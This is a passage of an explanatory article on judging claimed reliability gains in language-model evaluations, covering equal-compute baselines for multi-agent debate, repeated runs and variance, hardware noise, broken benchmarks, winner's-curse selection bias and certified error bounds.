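Their second graph covers FutureMath Basic, Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises, and is much less smooth. Deep Think's score starts at zero, reaches about 30% early, then fluctuates and ends at about 38%, while Aletheia scores about 46%. Luong and Mirrokni say the same scaling law carries over to harder mathematics. The general direction of the curve supports them, but its large swings make it a poor basis for predicting the gain from the next tenfold increase in compute.

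### Compute that the token count misses

Most comparisons of inference-time compute count tokens, which assumes that a given model does about the same amount of work for every token. Recurrent depth breaks this assumption. A language model normally passes each token through its stack of layers once, but a model with recurrent depth passes it through some of the layers several times before generating the next token, so it can do more work without writing more text. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design.

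A model with 60 layers might be able to repeat 40 of them. With one pass through those 40, each token goes through 60 layers. With four passes, it goes through 20 + 4 × 40 = 180, so 5,000 tokens take as much computation as 15,000 did with one pass. A graph of score against tokens would show only that the model had improved without using more tokens. OpenAI writes that it trained Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens. Using fewer tokens is good for customers who pay by the token, but the token count does not show how much computation the model does per task.

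The same doubt applies to the token counts in *Humanity's First Exam*, where GPT-6.2 Astra used far fewer reasoning tokens than Gemini 4 Carbon. If GPT-6.2 Astra also repeats layers, the gap in computation is smaller than the gap in tokens.

Price shows what a customer spends but is an unreliable guide to compute. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 at $30 per million output tokens and by November was charging $20 for the same model. Server load and the service level the customer bought affect waiting time. Outsiders who want to compare compute fairly therefore need models whose weights and software they can run themselves.

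## Testing whether a gain in reliability is real

A customer who pays twelve times as much for 16 attempts needs to know whether the answers really are more reliable. So does a company that is about to adopt a new checker or a higher effort setting. Anyone who has to accept or reject such a claim can work through five steps:

1. State whether the target is accuracy, coverage or consistency.
2. Compare the setups at equal tokens, and include one longer chain and a plain vote among them.
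3. Run each question several times.
4. Choose the best setup on one set of questions and score it on another.
5. Report the questions that got worse as well as the average.

The first step is to choose the target measure, because a change can raise one measure and lower another. In the earlier voting example, going from five samples per vote to 21 raised consistency but slightly lowered accuracy, so someone who asks each question once would use about four times the compute for slightly less accurate answers. Naming the target in advance also stops a tester from switching to whichever measure happened to rise.

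### Giving the baseline the same compute

Many claimed gains come from comparing a system that calls a model many times against a single answer at temperature zero. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers before settling on one. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the lead disappeared when the single model could also draw several samples.

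One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, tested a debate between five agents on 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and a plain vote over the five answers the agents gave before debating 74.7%. The debate was therefore 4.5 points more accurate than a single answer, but it was less accurate than the vote and used more compute.

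Token counts rarely match exactly, and they don't have to. If a baseline that uses fewer tokens does at least as well as the new method, the claim fails. To support the claim, the new method has to beat a baseline that uses at least as many. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the size of a fair vote. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each one reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

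KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate samples, where r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes, with the prompt making up the rest. With five agents, two rounds and an r of one half, the fair comparison is a vote of 20, not a vote of five.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this kind of comparison for methods in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control software around it. They gave three models five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks, without access to the tests. One attempt with the original harness succeeded 68.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.4% for the rewritten harness. When the model made five attempts with the original harness and picked one, it succeeded 72.3% of the time. However, on two sets of long games, rewriting the harness for each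 game beat an equal-budget baseline by 80% and 11% in relative terms.

The comparison should include a longer chain of reasoning because it may achieve the same gain with the least compute. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a single Qwen model with ten times the usual output limit and an instruction to work carefully scored 66.7% on a set of hard questions, using 619 tokens. A debate scored 60.7%, using 17,401 tokens. However, the instruction is a separate change from the higher limit, and it doesn't always help. It lowered another model, Ministral, from 24.7% to 18.7% on hard arithmetic problems.

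Systems given the same reasoning budget can do different amounts of work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares systems by the number of reasoning tokens requested, because the returned counts were unreliable. With a budget of 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.2% as a sequence of agents and 33.3% as a single agent, but the sequence also wrote 527 words of visible text, compared with 138. With budgets of 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent was ahead by 0.6 to 4.4 points.

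### Running each question several times

If a tester runs a question n times and c of the runs are right, the estimated consistency over k runs is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. With eight right runs out of ten, there are 210 ways to choose four runs, and 70 of them contain only right ones, so consistency over four is 33.3%. Coverage is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

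Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, instead of using the formula, overestimates consistency on average. For example, a question with a true success rate of 80% has a consistency over four runs of 41.0%. Over many tests of ten runs each, the formula averages 41.0%, while the fourth power of the observed rate averages 46.9%.

This invented test has five questions, each with ten runs of an old setup and ten of a new one.

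| Question | Old: right runs | Old: consistency over four | New: right runs | New: consistency over four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 100% | 7 | 16.7% |
| C | 8 | 33.3% | 9 | 60.0% |
| D | 3 | 0% | 8 | 33.3% |
| E | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Average | 62% | 46.7% | 68% | 42.0% |

The new setup raises accuracy by six points but lowers consistency by almost five points. Measuring the drop in consistency requires running each question more than once.

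Repeated runs also show how much a score varies by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

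A tester who uses the customary 5% significance threshold needs about 15.7 × (s/d)² runs of each setup to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d points, where s is the standard deviation of scores between runs. If s is 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes nine runs per setup, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. Noise isn't always that large. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on Arabic-centred models, reports that almost 90% of results varied by less than a point when each benchmark was run three times. The largest variation, up to 4.2 points, was on a test with only 100 questions.

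A simple rule is to accept a gain only if it exceeds the spread of repeated runs, meaning the gap between the highest and lowest results. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) used a rule of this kind to reject a gain of 18.7 points, where the spread was 20.3, and to accept a gain of 17.4 points on another measure, where the spread was 12.3. The rule is very strict, and it gets stricter as a tester adds runs because the spread tends to grow.

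### More runs or more questions

Bay and Yearick's analysis of correlated samples showed that repeated runs have limited value for predicting results on new questions. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little randomness to average out. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the uncertainty range by only 14% for the typical model and by at most 23% for any model. The study used a low temperature; a higher one would leave more randomness for repeats to average out.

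The variance of a score is (B + W/R) / N, where N is the number of questions, R is the number of runs per question, B is the variance of the success rate between questions and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. In the earlier voting example, B is 0.078 and W is 0.104 for single answers. Five runs on each of 100 questions give the score a standard deviation of 3.1 points, while one run on each of 500 questions, also 500 runs in total, gives 1.9 points. Even with unlimited runs on the 100 questions, the standard deviation would be 2.8 points.

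Treating repeated runs of a question as new questions makes a result look more certain than it is. Zhou and colleagues calculate that doing so would have made their uncertainty ranges about half as wide as they should be for predicting results on new problems. With the correct ranges, they could not tell which was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

### Hardware and faulty tests

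The computer that runs a test can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on the same command-line tasks under six limits on computing resources. The model scored six points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

Part of the cause was that the system shut down programs when they briefly exceeded their memory limit. Crashes and similar errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, but the score barely changed because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. With even more resources, the score rose because agents could use memory-intensive methods, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

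Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of under three points until the testers have documented and matched their settings, and suggests running tests at several times of day and on several days. Parallel sampling may need extra care, because if 16 agents share one machine, each has less memory than a single agent would, and a tester could mistake the effects of the shortage for a weakness of the method.

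Tests can also be wrong. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks in the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken. False passes matter more when a system makes many attempts, so it is worth reading some of the newly solved cases before trusting the score.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a tester tries 25 setups on the same 150 questions, each with a true error rate of 10%. Each should make about 15 errors, but some will make fewer by luck. If their errors are independent, the best of the 25 will make only about eight on average, an apparent error rate of 5.5%. On new questions, its error rate should be about 10%. The AIMO 3 prompt that scored 41, then 38 and 34, may have been selected for a lucky first score in the same way.

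Li and Long used real records to measure how picking the best of many setups affects the limit calculated for its error rate. They tried 25 setups of gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, combining three prompts, two temperatures and four vote sizes, plus a rule for stopping early. In each of 3,000 trials, they picked the setup with the fewest errors on 150 random questions and calculated the usual 95% upper limit on its error rate. Such a limit should be too low about 5% of the time, but it was below the chosen setup's error rate on the remaining questions in 22.5% of trials.

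With only four or five setups to choose from, the limit was too low in 8% to 9% of trials. The winner's apparent advantage averaged between 0.5 and 2.0 points, smaller than in the invented example, partly because real setups tend to fail on the same questions.

Public rankings have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified and estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of the two tied leaders' 79.2% scores. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

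The bias grows when a system tunes itself repeatedly on a few questions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models write new versions of their own instructions, four at a time, and keep the best one if it beat the current version. When they used 16 questions to choose, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about six points.

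Testing the winning setup on fresh questions works because its luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. The second set works fully only once, because a tester who sees the score, changes the setup and tests it there again has started using the second set to choose a setup too.

### A limit that pays for the search

Li and Long offer a remedy for testers who want to use all their questions for choosing. They calculate a wider limit on the winner's error rate, which grows with the number of setups the tester tried. If the winner's observed error rate is q, the certified limit is the value of p above q that satisfies

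q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = [ln M + ln(2√n × n(n + 1)/δ)] / n,

where M is the number of setups, n is the number of questions and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is too low, here 0.05. The left side measures how surprising an observed rate of q would be if the true rate were p. On the right, ln M pays for the search. The other term pays for chance and for the freedom to stop adding questions at any time. The tester has to list the setups before seeing any results, and the questions have to resemble the ones the system will face in use.

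In the main GSM8K test, the researchers compared votes of one, three, five and nine samples on 659 questions. The vote of five had the lowest error rate, 0.039, and the same error rate on the other 660 questions. The certified limit on its error rate was nearly three times as high, at 0.109. In 12,000 trials across four sets of records, limits calculated this way were never too low, which suggests that they are higher than necessary to keep the risk of being too low at 5%.

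Most of that width doesn't come from the search. Trying 25 setups instead of four would raise the limit only from 0.109 to about 0.113. A tester who fixes the number of questions in advance can use a simpler version of the bound, which gives 0.066.

Fresh questions work even better. At an error rate of 0.039, the winner makes 26 errors on the 660 questions in the second half of GSM8K, and the usual 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 0.054. This limit is valid because those questions were not used to choose the winner. The certificate is therefore most useful when labelled questions are scarce, or when nobody can guarantee that the second set will stay unused during selection.

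### Counting the questions that got worse

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on many questions falls, as Bahuguna found when voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most GPQA questions. The number of questions that get worse also affects how far to trust the gain. Suppose a new setup fixes 30 wrong answers on a 500-question test and breaks 20 right ones, a net gain of two percentage points. If the two setups were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this favourable would happen about 10% of the time. If the new setup instead fixes ten answers and breaks none, the gain is still two points, but a split that favourable would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 tries.

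Comparing two setups question by question removes a lot of noise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, Li and Long needed 935 questions to establish this way that a vote of nine answers beats a single answer. They would have needed about 21,000 if they had waited until the two setups' separate confidence intervals no longer overlapped.

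As in the tests of planted instructions, some results will change even if nothing has improved. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of models that operate particle-physics software, ran ten models five times on 28 tasks. The average scores varied little, with a typical standard deviation of 1.3 points, but 49 of the 280 model-task pairs passed in some runs and failed in others. Running the old setup twice shows how many changes to expect from chance alone.

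The same caution applies to question B in the table above. Its correct runs fell from ten to seven, but if both setups had the same success rate, all three failures would still occur in the new one about 10% of the time. More runs of B would show whether the new setup is less reliable on it. If it is, a user who depends on questions like B should keep the old setup, even if the new one has a higher average.

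### How many answers it takes to show that errors are rare

A system that makes no mistakes in 50 answers may still have an error rate of several percent. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is (1 − e)^n. For an e of 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 answers, so it takes about 300 answers, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%. For 0.1% it takes about 3,000. Any mistake means more answers are needed, and the tester should fix the number of answers in advance.

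| Wrong answers among them | Answers needed to show an error rate under 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Testing for consistency requires larger tests. If errors occur at random, a model that gets all four runs right 99% of the time must have an error rate of about 0.25% per run. Showing that the rate is that low takes almost 1,200 answers without an error.

The certificate needs more questions because it also accounts for the search among setups and the freedom to stop at any time. Li and Long calculate that certifying an error rate of at most 2% takes 8,917 questions for a setup that has an error rate of 1% and was chosen from four. Choosing from 24 setups raises this only to 9,546.

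Ten runs on each of 30 questions do not count as 300 independent answers. A system that always fails on 5% of questions and never fails on the rest would make no mistakes on this test 21% of the time. On 300 different questions, it would almost certainly fail at least once. Near-copies of a question cause a milder version of the same problem, so Kelly and colleagues treated each family of four similar prompts as one unit when calculating their uncertainty ranges.
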